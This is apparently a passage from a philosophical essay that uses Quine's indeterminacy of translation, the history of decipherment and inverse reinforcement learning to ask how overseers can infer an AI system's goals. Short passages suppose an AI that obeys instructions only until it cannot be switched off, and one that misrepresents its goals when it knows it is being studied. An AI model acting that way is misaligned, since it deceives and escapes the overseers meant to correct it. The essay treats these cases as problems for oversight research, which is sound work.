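"Cup is dirty" is true on the ordinary reading because the cup is dirty. It is true on the rival reading because "Cup" names the bowl and "is dirty" applies to the bowl. "Lamp is dirty" is false on both readings. "Cup is left of Lamp" is true on both, since the rival list for "is left of" includes the pair bowl–cup.

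In general, an object *a* belongs to a set *F* exactly when its proxy *f*(*a*) belongs to the set of proxies *f*(*F*), so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" and "or" also keep theirs, because their truth depends only on the truth of the simpler ones. "Everything is dirty" stays false because the predicate is still true of only two of the three things. The truth values also still match when the world changes. If someone washes the cup, "is dirty" stops being true of the cup on one reading and of the bowl on the other, so "Cup is dirty" becomes false on both.

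The interpreter has to change the names and the predicates together. If the interpreter changed only the names, "Lamp" would name the cup, which is dirty, so "Lamp is dirty" would be true even though every speaker denies it.

Suppose a robot's goal is that Cup be clean. On the rival reading, the robot wants the bowl to be the proxy of a clean thing. The bowl is the proxy of a clean thing exactly when the cup is clean, so the robot should wash the cup on either reading.

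Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, denies that such readings fit the evidence equally well. In his example, London's proxy is Mount Everest. If he got strong evidence that Everest had never existed, he would still agree that London is foggy, but not that London's proxy is the proxy of a foggy place. So the same evidence affects the two sentences differently. A defender of Quine could specify that London is its own proxy if Everest doesn't exist. Reynolds replies that the rival translation would still support extra inferences, for instance that something is London's proxy. This is a good objection to Quine's claim that *all* the evidence stays the same, but it doesn't affect the mathematical result that the truth values of sentences don't settle what their words refer to.

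### From rival manuals to no fact of the matter

Even a perfect tie between two manuals doesn't show that neither is correct. Quine's route to that conclusion has three premises:

1. The evidence for a translation consists of how speakers are disposed to speak and respond in observable circumstances.
2. Rival manuals can fit all those dispositions.
3. Nothing else in the world could make one of the manuals correct.

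If these are true, there is no fact about which manual is right.

Quine gives no worked example of two complete manuals to support the second premise, explaining that producing one would mean translating a whole language twice, independently. His critics have mostly focused on his rabbit example instead. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that predicates narrow the possible translations. Suppose speakers assent to "white gavagai" in front of a white rabbit, but not in front of a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts, the white foot is a white gavagai, and they should have assented. We can therefore learn what speakers count as one gavagai from how much of the animal has to be white. Quine had defended rival translations by translating "is the same as" differently, but Evans's evidence doesn't depend on translating that phrase first.

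A defender of the parts reading can translate "white" as "part of a white animal" when it occurs with "gavagai", but needs another meaning elsewhere, because speakers also call huts and pebbles white. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard side with Quine here because they think some adjusted translation will always fit, however unnatural it looks. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, observes that the literature doesn't give the rival interpretations in detail, which makes it hard to judge how contorted they would have to be. Evans probably showed that the rivals are more complicated than Quine suggested, but not that there are none. If so, it matters whether a translation's simplicity is evidence about the speakers or merely a convenience for the linguist.

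Quine's argument about whole sentences relies on underdetermination. A translator who has matched all the observation sentences, and who believes that space is curved, could still attribute either a curved-space or a flat-space theory to the speakers. Robert Kirk objected that this shows indeterminacy only if the matched observation sentences are the only facts about translation, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

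Noam Chomsky objected to the step to "no fact". He argued in 1968 that physics is underdetermined too, yet physicists don't conclude that there are no facts about the world, so linguists shouldn't draw that conclusion about translation. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point. Even if we settled on one theory of nature that answered every physical question, he argued, those answers would not determine which translation manual was correct, and there would be no further facts to decide it.

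That answer depends heavily on the third premise. Quine showed at most that rival manuals would fit the facts about a speaker's assent and dissent. He never showed that they would fit all the facts about the speaker's brain, which is also part of nature. Chomsky's objection therefore stands unless Quine has a good reason to ignore the brain.

Lewis also rejected the third premise. In 1974 he wrote that if radically different interpretations of Karl met all six of his constraints, this would prove only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Milder differences didn't trouble him, and he distrusted any method that was supposed to settle whether "gavagai" was true of rabbits or of their time-slices. He later added a constraint in response to Hilary Putnam's more general version of the argument. He held that some properties are more *natural* than others, and that when several properties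 fit a word equally well on the other constraints, the word refers to the most natural one.

Lewis illustrated his rule with Nelson Goodman's invented colour *grue*. On one version, "grue" applies to green things up to a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Before that time, a speaker who calls emeralds "green" might mean either green or grue. Lewis's rule selects green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. It also selects rabbits over undetached rabbit parts.

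Putnam's general reply to added constraints was that stating one only adds words to our theory, and an interpreter can reassign those words too. A follower of Lewis can answer that naturalness belongs to the world and constrains reference whether or not anyone describes it. *Mereological Sums and Singular Terms* instead questions whether fundamental physics, the ultimate source of Lewis's distinction, makes rabbits more natural than collections of rabbit parts.

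Training might lead an AI system to group things in a wholly unnatural way, such as treating images differently depending on a watermark. An interpreter who always chose the most natural candidate would then be wrong about the system. Naturalness is a sensible prior, but evidence should be able to override it.

### Whether to look inside

Quine left the brain out because he was studying the usage that a community teaches its members, and each member's brain is wired differently. "To look deep into the subject's head would be inappropriate even if feasible", he wrote. He discussed a bilingual whose brain links the sentences of one language to those of the other. A second bilingual might have different links, yet speak each language just as the first does and differ only when asked to translate. The links would show how one person translates, and Quine saw no reason why the rest of us should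 have to translate the same way.

This is reasonable for the meanings of shared words, but it is a poor reason to ignore the inside of an AI system when we want to know its goals. In that case, we want to know how the wiring of one network, or of exact copies of it, guides its choices.

Two readings that predict the same behaviour are therefore tied if only behaviour counts as evidence, but counting internal mechanisms as well may break the tie. For example, an interpreter might defend translating "gavagai" as "rabbit parts" by giving "white" two meanings. If the speaker were a neural network, researchers could check whether it processes "white" differently next to "gavagai". If it used the same process everywhere, the double meaning would be the interpreter's invention, and researchers would have tested the simpler reading rather than assumed it.

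Proxy readings are much harder to eliminate this way. Suppose researchers find an activation pattern that appears whenever the cup is in view. Someone could still say that it represents the bowl, under the description "the cup's proxy". Most people would answer that the cup, not the bowl, causes the pattern. A follower of Putnam could then reinterpret the word "causes". Reynolds replies that reinterpreting it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept such reinterpretations. I see no practical reason for an overseer to accept them, since they would never change a prediction.

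### Logs with more than one correct version

Marcus Ashby's *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a poster at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), raises this problem for Chalmers's proposal for thought logging. Several incompatible interpretations might make equally good rational sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation. There would then be no single sequence of beliefs and desires to log, and the entries would depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. Because the objection covers internal organisation as well as behaviour, examining the network's internals isn't guaranteed to solve the problem.

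Ashby's abstract doesn't contain a pair of rival logs, but Jeffrey's decision theory provides one. One log of Kurt's thoughts could give rain a 25 per cent chance and another could give it 40 per cent, since either number can be made to fit his preferences. Both logs would predict the same choices, so an overseer could use either to predict what Kurt would do. But the overseer couldn't rely on either to decide whether to take an umbrella, because the chance of rain it gave would partly reflect how the interpreter had set the scale.

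Ashby concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation. A more modest option is to record only what the surviving interpretations share. For Kurt, that would mean recording which outcomes he prefers to which, and leaving out the probabilities unless further evidence determined them.

### When the ambiguity matters

Davidson accepted that reference is inscrutable but thought this was harmless. He said we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome if we also took "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He compared the choice to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The numbers differ, but nobody concludes that temperature is unreal, and problems arise only if we mix the scales.

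The comparison suggests a test for an overseer who has two readings of a system's goal that both fit everything it has done so far. The overseer can ask whether the two would predict different conduct in any situation, including those nobody has tried. If they never would, the overseer can use whichever is more convenient. Otherwise, they are competing predictions, and choosing the wrong one could be harmful.

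Suppose an AI system runs a rabbit farm, and its log records a desire for "more gavagai". On one reading, it wants more rabbits. On another, it wants more rabbit parts but counts all the parts of one rabbit as a single item. These two readings always imply the same choices. On a third reading, based on the rabbit fusion, it wants a greater total weight of rabbit. This also fits the record if every rabbit so far has weighed the same. But if the system can have either ten one-kilogram rabbits or six two-kilogram rabbits, it will take the ten if it wants more rabbits, and the six, which weigh twelve kilograms in total, if it wants more weight. The overseer should offer that choice before leaving the system in charge.

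Other interpretations of a system's goal make different predictions only in situations that would be dangerous to test. A goal can have the same structure as grue. For example, a system might aim to follow instructions, or to follow them only until nobody can switch it off. Its behaviour would eventually show which goal it had, but by then the overseer could do nothing about it. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour in this way, and evidence from inside the system would be most useful in these cases.

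Agreement in a long series of trials isn't enough to show that the choice between two readings is harmless. We know that the cup and bowl readings always agree because we constructed one from the other and can prove that every sentence keeps its truth value. We have no such proof for two readings that researchers arrived at separately, such as "it tidies" and "it makes neat-looking patterns", and an overseer should expect them to disagree somewhere.

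## What the record of decipherment shows

No decipherer of an ancient script has ever produced what Quine imagined, two complete translations of one language that both fit all the evidence. Decipherers usually begin with no good reading or with many bad ones, and in several famous cases they have ended with one that nearly every specialist accepts. Their record is useful here because they had no speaker to question and we now know which of them were right.

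A decipherer may not know the script, which is how the signs stand for sounds or words. They may also not know the language the signs record.

| Case | Script at the outset | Language | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian hieroglyphs | Unknown | Known through a descendant, Coptic | Read from 1822 |
| Ugaritic | Unknown | New, but close to Hebrew | Read within about a year |
| Maya | Misunderstood | Descendants still spoken | Read from the 1950s onwards |
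| Linear B | Unknown | Greek, though nobody knew it | Read in 1952 |
| Etruscan | Known | No well-understood relative | Sounds clear, much of the meaning lost |
| Linear A | Partly known, through Linear B | Unknown | Undeciphered |
| Rongorongo | Unknown | Probably an older form of Rapa Nui | Undeciphered |

In all four successes, scholars already knew the language or a relative of it. Linear B is the most instructive of the four because the people working on it did not realize this was true of its language.

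### Linear B

Arthur Evans began digging up clay tablets at Knossos, in Crete, in 1900. Nobody could read them for half a century, but many were recognizable as inventories because they had a small picture of a pig or a chariot followed by a number. According to *Linear B Tablet from Pylos*, the first step was to separate these pictures from the other signs, of which there were about 85. That is too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable, such as *ka* or *ti*.

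Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, worked out relationships between the signs without guessing any of their sounds. Michael Ventris, the architect who later deciphered the script, called hers the first systematic programme of this kind (quoted in Palaima 2017). She found sets of three words that began alike and ended differently, as words do in a language with grammatical endings. The University of Cambridge explains her reasoning with the Italian for "good", *buono* or *buona*. A syllabic script would spell these *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. The signs for *no* and *na* look unrelated, but they must share a consonant.

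Two word families from Knossos show how much can be inferred this way. In modern sound values, which Kober didn't have, one runs *ko-no-si-ja*, *ko-no-si-jo*, *ko-no-so* and the other *pa-i-ti-ja*, *pa-i-ti-jo*, *pa-i-to*. In the first family, *si* and *so* share the stem's final consonant, as *ti* and *to* do in the second. Since both families take the same endings, *si* and *ti* share one vowel, and *so* and *to* share another. The four signs therefore fit into a grid with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, even before anyone knows which consonants and vowels they are.

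Kober had placed ten signs in this way before she died in 1950. Ventris extended the grid, and Chadwick (1970), the classicist who joined him after the breakthrough, reproduces the version of 28 September 1951. In the grid, giving one sign a sound also fixed the consonant of its row and the vowel of its column, so a wrong guess would turn words throughout the tablets into nonsense.

Ventris then guessed that Kober's families were the names of Cretan towns and the adjectives formed from them, which PRI (2013) compares to "Brooklyn" and "Brooklynite". *The decipherment of Linear B* (2024) recounts that he had noticed these patterns were missing from a large part of the material, which makes sense if they were local names. Place names are a good target because they often survive a change of language.

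One of the words began with a sign that was common at the start of words, which suggested a plain vowel, probably *a*. A similar sign in a later Cypriot script, which scholars could read, suggested *ni* for the third sign. The result, *a-?-ni-?*, fit Amnisos, the port of Knossos, which would be spelled *a-mi-ni-so*. With *so* and *ni* in place, the grid gave *?o-no-so* for another word, which looked like Knossos. Others had tried Cypriot values on Linear B without success. Ventris succeeded with them because his grid carried each value over to other signs, where a wrong value could be detected.

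Town names alone don't identify a language, any more than "Mississippi" shows that Americans speak Ojibwe. But the same sound values kept producing Greek words. For instance, the word *to-so*, which appeared next to totals, closely resembles the Greek for "so much". This evidence went against Ventris's own theory that the language was related to Etruscan. He announced in a BBC broadcast on 1 July 1952 that the tablets must be in Greek, as Judson describes in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*. At the time, he had values for about two-thirds of the signs. Nearly a sixth still lack a secure value, mostly because they are rare, but this has not put the rest in doubt.

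The best confirmation came from a tablet that Carl Blegen's team dug up at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, in 1952. When Blegen tried Ventris's values on it the following year, a line with a drawing of tripod cauldrons and the number 2 came out as *ti-ri-po-de*, the Greek form for exactly two tripods. The words beside drawings of jars read "four-eared" where the jar had four handles, "three-eared" where it had three, and "earless" where it had none.

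The classicist Arthur Beattie alleged in 1958 that Ventris had seen the tablet before finishing his decipherment, which would have made it useless as a test. According to the encyclopedia article *PY Ta 641*, Blegen answered that the tablet had been locked away until late July, after Ventris had settled on Greek, and had stayed illegible until the next year. Both men assumed that the tablet counted as evidence only if Ventris hadn't used it in the decipherment.

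### A bilingual, a relative and a bad alphabet

The Rosetta Stone, found in 1799, has one decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, but scholars could not use it like a dictionary. Jean-François Champollion started with royal names, which Egyptian scribes enclosed in an oval. He compared the oval for Ptolemy with one for Cleopatra from another monument and found the signs for *p*, *o* and *l* in the right positions in both. The same sound values also worked on the names of much older native pharaohs, such as Ramesses, which showed that the Egyptians had used phonetic signs for more than foreign names. Champollion then used his knowledge of Coptic to work out what many of the words meant.

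Scholars deciphered Ugaritic without a bilingual text. Archaeologists found the first tablets in Syria in 1929. The script had about 30 signs, so it was probably an alphabet. Hans Bauer in Germany assumed that the language resembled Hebrew and looked for signs that behaved like common Semitic prefixes and endings. He got some letters wrong, partly because he misread a word on an axe as the word for "axe". Édouard Dhorme and Charles Virolleaud in France corrected them, and by the end of 1930 scholars could read the texts. They could correct a bad guess within months because they had enough text and knew a closely related language.

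The Maya script took far longer to decipher, even though millions of people still speak Mayan languages. In the 1560s the Spanish bishop Diego de Landa asked a Maya man to write the letters of the alphabet. The Maya had no alphabet, so when Landa said "be", the Spanish name of the letter B, the man wrote the sign for the syllable *be*. Later scholars tried using Landa's list as an alphabet, got nonsense and rejected it.

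In 1952 the Soviet linguist Yuri Knorozov saw that Landa's list could be a record of syllables. Two signs stand above a picture of a turkey in a Maya book. Landa gave the first as *ku*, and one Mayan word for turkey is *kutz*, so the second should be *tzu*. That second sign also begins the word above a picture of a dog. The next sign in that word is one Landa gave as *l*, and *tzul* is an old word for dog. The leading Mayanist, Eric Thompson, rejected the idea, and most of the field accepted it only around the time of his death in 1975. For those twenty years, the matches between signs and pictures were a better guide than expert opinion.

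### Readings that never had to pass a test

Two centuries before Champollion, the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher published long translations of hieroglyphic inscriptions. He thought each sign was a symbol for a sacred idea. He read the name of the pharaoh Apries, on an obelisk in Rome, as a statement about obtaining the blessings of Osiris and the Nile through ceremonies. Kircher correctly recognised that Coptic descends from ancient Egyptian, which Champollion later relied on. But his method could produce a religious meaning for any series of signs, so reading more of them could not have shown him that he was wrong.

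Scholars can pronounce Etruscan, because the Etruscans borrowed their alphabet from the Greeks, but they only partly understand it. Most of the more than 10,000 surviving inscriptions are short and name the dead or dedicate an object. Scholars understand those formulas and some hundreds of words, but a long text on an unusual subject is still largely obscure. Similarly, an interpreter who can reliably pick out every "word" in an AI system's activations might still not know what many of them mean.

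Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares about 60 syllabic signs with Linear B, which developed from it. If those signs kept their sounds, scholars can pronounce much of Linear A too, but the words don't clearly match any language they know. They do know that *ku-ro* means "total", because it appears at the end of lists next to the sum of the numbers above it. Scholars can work this out from the arithmetic without knowing a related language, but they can't use the same method on a prayer, which has no numbers to add up.

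This has changed little recently. *Longest Known Linear A Inscription* (languagehat, 2025) quotes a report of an ivory object from Knossos with about 119 signs, more than any other known Linear A text. In June 2026 a self-taught AI engineer, Tom Di Mino, said he had read Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, 2026), by a writer who knows him, reported that specialists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. Cyrus Gordon argued for a Semitic reading in 1957 without persuading the field. Until Di Mino's proposed sign values yield readings of inscriptions he didn't use to find them, there is little reason to treat his attempt differently from earlier ones.

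In December 2026 the news site Arkeonews published Leman Altuntaş's report on a study of the Phaistos Disk, a stamped clay disk from Crete. Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne assigned experimental sounds to all 45 of its signs and found that the result could resemble Linear A. Davis stresses that this is an experiment, not a decipherment, according to Ancient Origins' *Was the Phaistos Disk Written in a Secret Script*.

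Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, may be the most discouraging case. Its language was probably an older form of Rapa Nui, which people there still speak. But slave raids and epidemics in the 1860s killed those who could read the script, and only about two dozen inscribed objects survive. Specialists agree on little except that one passage is a lunar calendar. Knowing the language is evidently not enough to decipher a script when there is too little text and nothing to connect it to.

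### How much text is enough

For ciphers, the amount of text needed can be calculated. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon defined the *unicity distance*, which is roughly the length at which only one key still gives a sensible message. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, writes it as

unicity distance = key length in bits ÷ redundancy in bits per letter

A simple substitution cipher always replaces a given letter with the same substitute. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1 possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶ or 2^88.4, so specifying one takes 88.4 bits. Each letter of a message could carry 4.7 bits if all strings of letters were equally likely, but English is predictable enough that it carries only about 1.5. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. Dividing 88.4 by 3.2 gives 27.6, so on average it takes about 28 letters of ciphertext to determine the key.

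Each new letter of the message cuts the number of wrong keys that give plausible English by a factor of about nine. After 20 letters, some 22 million keys would be left. After 40, the chance that any wrong key remains is less than one in 800 billion. This count is slightly too strict, because many of those keys differ only in letters that a short message doesn't contain. York University's *Information Theory* (2005) allows for this, assumes a redundancy of 2.7 bits, and estimates that about 22 letters are enough.

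The 3.2 in the formula is specific to English. A solver who doesn't know the language has no such figure, and even with one couldn't tell a sensible message from a senseless one. The solver must also work out the vocabulary. If each new word might have any of 1,000 meanings, it adds about 10 bits to the key. In a short text where most words occur once, the key grows about as fast as the evidence, so reading further doesn't help.

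In *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, the historian Benedek Láng (2025) describes the extreme case of a solver who claims that a text is a string of nouns without grammar. Such a solver can fit any nouns to the text, and someone else can fit the names of demons equally well. Interpreters do much the same when they explain each new thing an AI system does by giving it another desire.

The formula can be applied to the messages of the Zodiac Killer, an American murderer who wrote to newspapers in code. One 340-character message went unsolved for decades. A historian of cryptography proposed a reading of the first half, about 170 characters, that needed nearly 100 different cipher symbols. If each of 100 symbols can stand for any letter, the key contains about 470 bits and the unicity distance is about 147 letters. The deciphered text was only slightly longer than that, which left almost no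 room for error, and specialists rejected the reading. In 2020 David Oranchak and his collaborators solved the whole message. Others repeated their work with similar results, and the FBI confirmed the solution.

### Machines that decipher

In 2010 Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight wrote the first program to decipher a dead language from unmatched texts. They gave it Ugaritic words and a body of Hebrew, without saying which words corresponded. It had to match the alphabets and find the *cognates*, words in the two languages that descend from the same ancestral word. It found the right Hebrew cognate for 60.4 per cent of the Ugaritic words that had one.

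Luo, Cao and Barzilay raised this to 65.9 per cent in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019), and then tried Linear B. Their program alternates between two steps. A neural network learns to respell words of the lost language in the known one. A second procedure then pairs up the two vocabularies so that the respellings are as close as possible to real words, and the network learns again from those pairs. Davidson's interpreter also alternates, between adjusting meanings and adjusting beliefs.

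When every one of 919 Linear B words had a Greek partner, Luo and colleagues' program matched 84.7 per cent correctly. In a harder test, they gave it only 455 Greek names to match with the same 919 words, so about half the words had no partner, and it got 67.3 per cent of the cognates right. This test imitates Ventris's use of place names, but the program had Greek from the start, while Ventris had to discover that the language was Greek.

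The program also had some knowledge of how languages change built in, such as the assumption that cognates keep their sounds in the same order and mostly pair off one to one. On Ugaritic, accuracy fell to zero without the part that favours the same order, and to 8.6 per cent without the pairing procedure. We have no comparable knowledge of how an AI system's concepts diverge from ours, so I would not expect a similar program to work on goals until we do.

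Ciphers in known languages have become much easier to break. The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Relevant data is scarcer for the rest, and Tomokiyo thinks some may stay unsolved for years.

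*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the same model breaking a wartime German Enigma message. The model chose a promising message, guessed that the place name "Rosenow" occurred twice in a row, and wrote software to search for a key that would produce that text. Like Ventris, the model made a guess and tested its consequences, but it used a computer to do the testing.

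Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced the most interesting solution for our purposes. A 1653 book by the Scottish royalist Thomas Urquhart ends with two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, explains that these lines come after 32 numbered paragraphs. Fable used each number to count words into the corresponding paragraph and took the first letter of the word it reached. The letters form a rhyming couplet that asks God to uphold Charles II.

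Sixty-four letters of English have about 205 bits of redundancy. Even if Fable had tried a million different rules, that would offset only 20 of those bits, so the result can't be a coincidence as long as other people get the same letters when they count. Some commenters on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) doubt whether the original 1653 edition contains the cipher, since Jaff worked from an 1834 reprint. If it doesn't, someone else may have written the cipher, but a forger would also have needed the rule.

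A similar rule deciphers all but nine letters of a longer cipher by Urquhart. Of the 275 readable positions, 231 fit exactly and 44 are off by one to three words. If a solver could slip by up to three words either way at every position, there would be seven words to choose from, or 2.8 bits of freedom per letter. That is nearly as much as the 3.2 bits of redundancy, so a determined solver could extract almost any message. The reading is still safe with only 44 slips, most of them traceable to things like hyphens. Anyone who proposes a goal for an AI system and then excuses the actions that don't fit should likewise count how many they excuse.

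### Whales

Ventris, who deciphered Linear B, already knew what a jar was, but someone listening to sperm whales shares neither a language with them nor much of a way of life. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask whether translation could still be possible without any matched pairs of sentences. They assume we can judge how plausible an English sentence is as something a whale might communicate. A language model could supply these judgements. The method then chooses the translator that makes the whole collection of translations most plausible.

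A small Welsh example shows how the pattern of who eats whom can be used to translate words without a dictionary. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals). The Welsh ones are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it should be "shark", and then *eog* has to be "salmon".

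Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit on the error in a simplified model of this kind. Leaving out constant factors, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most about

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* and *r* are the numbers of concepts in English and in the other language, *d* is the average number of links each concept has to others, *m* is the number of sentences observed, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two languages agree about which links hold. Observing more sentences shrinks only the second term. If α halves, each concept needs four times as many links to keep the first term the same. So a rich communication system may be easier to translate than a poor one, and beyond some point more data cannot make up for too little agreement between the languages.

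The theorem also assumes that a correct translator exists and is among the candidates. For whale talk that has no English equivalent, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid fluent in both languages who would have to say "something about echolocation". They also admit that plausible output doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural. The human simulator in the diamond vault would produce such a conversation.

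Real whale research has not reached this stage. In 2024 researchers with Project CETI, which aims to translate sperm whale communication, analysed nearly 9,000 *codas*, short patterns of clicks, from whales in the Caribbean. They found 18 rhythms and five tempos, which the whales combine and vary according to what other whales are doing. In 2025 members of the project reported that the clicks also differ in quality, a little as vowels do. Like Kober's work on Linear B, these findings describe how the signals are built but not what they mean. Researchers also have no equivalent of the tripod drawing against which to check a proposed meaning.

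### What counted as confirmation

Decipherers found their first clues in very different ways, and several started from a mistake. But people checked the accepted readings in more similar ways. Ventris's sound values worked on a tablet he hadn't seen, and anyone could apply them. Láng uses the same test for ciphers in general, requiring that someone else can apply the proposed key to another part of the text and get a meaningful result. For an AI system, researchers could write down a proposed goal, give it to colleagues who know nothing else about the system, and see whether those colleagues can predict its choices in new situations. Researchers can create those situations themselves, which gives them a large advantage over decipherers, who have to wait for new tablets to be found.

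A reading should also account for nearly all of the text, or at least for passages the solver didn't pick. Michael Drosnin's *The Bible Code* claimed to find predictions in the Hebrew Bible by reading letters at equal intervals. The mathematician Brendan McKay and others used the same technique to find "predictions" of the assassinations of Lincoln, Gandhi and Kennedy in *Moby-Dick*. Láng notes that such methods explain a few letters and ignore the rest. Similarly, anyone with a million transcripts from a chatbot can find ten in which it seems to want power and ten in which it seems to avoid it.

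The drawings on the tripod tablet and the sums in Linear A gave scholars evidence of the content that didn't depend on the reading. In the Rohonc Codex, a manuscript in an invented script, Gábor Tokai and Levente Király read numbers that agree with the Gospels, such as five loaves, two fish and twelve baskets. Láng finds their solution convincing but warns that nobody can confirm a code whose signs stand for whole words as quickly or completely as a cipher. The effects of an AI system's actions can provide evidence like the drawings did. If researchers read its internal state as a plan to delete a file, they can check whether the file is gone. They can't check a goal this way if the system has had no chance to pursue it.

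Reliable bilingual texts are rarer than they seem. One French ambassador's encrypted paragraph from 1574 may have been too short to solve by analysis, but Sergey Ryabov found another of his letters with the decipherment written in the margin, as *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) reports. A model's explanation of itself, set beside its activations, may be less reliable than that marginal note. The clerk who wrote the note had the key, whereas the model might, like Landa's informant, honestly answer a question it has understood differently. Researchers can make a more trustworthy equivalent of a bilingual text by training a model to have a goal they have chosen, so that they know the right answer in advance.

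Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may be related to ours, and that relation could help us interpret them as Hebrew helped scholars read the related language Ugaritic. Whether the relation is close enough has to be measured, and researchers have had some success in matching the word embeddings of two languages without a dictionary. The clerks at Pylos, however, were recording jars and did not know that anyone would later try to decipher their records. An AI system may know that people are trying to infer its goals, and if it does, it can act differently.

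## Inferring goals from behaviour, and tests that separate rival goals

A system that knows people are studying it can misdescribe its goals, but it must act to achieve them. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, infers goals from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it.

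The observer's data is a *policy*, which gives the agent's choice in every situation, or the probability of each choice. The observer must also assume a *behavioural model*, an account of how an agent with a given reward function chooses. In the simplest model, the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, it usually takes the better action, and does so more often when the difference in value is larger. If one action is worth *d* more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other are e^(β*d*) to 1, where β measures how reliably the agent chooses the better action.

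### Many rewards for one policy

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000, they already knew that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. If an agent always chooses the best action, a reward function fits its behaviour as long as no other policy would give a higher expected total reward. A reward of 0 for everything always fits, because it makes no action better than any other.

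*Potential shaping* produces less obvious rivals. Take any number Φ(*s*) for each state *s*, and replace the reward R for moving from *s* to *s*′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Suppose a robot in a hall can go straight to the sink, or go to a table first and bring back a dirty cup. Its task ends at the sink. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 2 for the hall, 10 for the table and 0 for the sink.

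| Move | R | γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to table | 0 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Table to sink | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Hall to sink | 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |

Under R, the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the direct route is worth 4. Under R′, the detour is worth 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7 and the direct route is worth 2. The detour is worth 5 more under both reward functions, because the added terms cancel along each route and leave only −Φ(hall), which is the same for both routes.

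R rewards bringing the cup to the sink, while R′ rewards reaching the table and gives nothing for the delivery. Under R′, each extra step at the table earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the robot leaves at once, though an observer who read R′ as "it likes being at the table" would expect it to linger. Shaping never changes the best policy, however someone rearranges the rooms, so this ambiguity is nearly as harmless as Davidson's choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It can do harm if the discount changes. With γ at 0.3 and the rewards in the table unchanged, a robot with R would go straight to the sink (4 against 3), while a robot with R′ would still visit the table (7 against 2).

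In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much uncertainty about an agent's goal remains under each common model of its behaviour. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its goal than a flawless one, provided the observer knows how it makes them. If the delivery were worth 5 instead of 10, the detour would still win, by 4.5 to 4, so a flawless robot would behave identically. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 would take the detour at odds of about 148 to 1 if the delivery were worth 10, but only about 1.6 to 1 if it were worth 5.

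Even then, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains, since the gap of 5 is the same under R and R′. A more troublesome ambiguity, about chance, also remains. If a lift takes the robot to the kitchen half the time and to the study half the time, a reward of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the study has the same average as a reward of 5 for each, so no behaviour in that building can separate them. If an engineer then rewired the lift to go only to the study, a robot with the first reward would stop using it.

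### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

All of this assumes that the observer has the right behavioural model, and nobody has one for people. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and don't mind risk, but behavioural research contradicts both. Skalse and Abate conclude that very small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

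Under the Boltzmann formula, an agent that chooses one of two options 99.99 per cent of the time prefers it by ln 9,999, or about 9.2 units. If the agent also picks the wrong option by accident once in a hundred choices, the observer sees it choose the preferred option about 99 per cent of the time and infers a preference of only about 4.6 units. The same error rate hardly affects a mild preference that shows up as 60 per cent, so the observer misjudges how much of one thing the agent would give up to get the other.

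Being wrong about the agent's options can be worse. If the tidying robot leaves a cup on the floor because its camera can't see it, an observer who assumes the robot could see the cup will conclude that it wants the cup left there. Experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 confirmed that wrong models cause large errors but, encouragingly, also found that the errors shrink as the models improve.

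### A goal, or a failure to reach it

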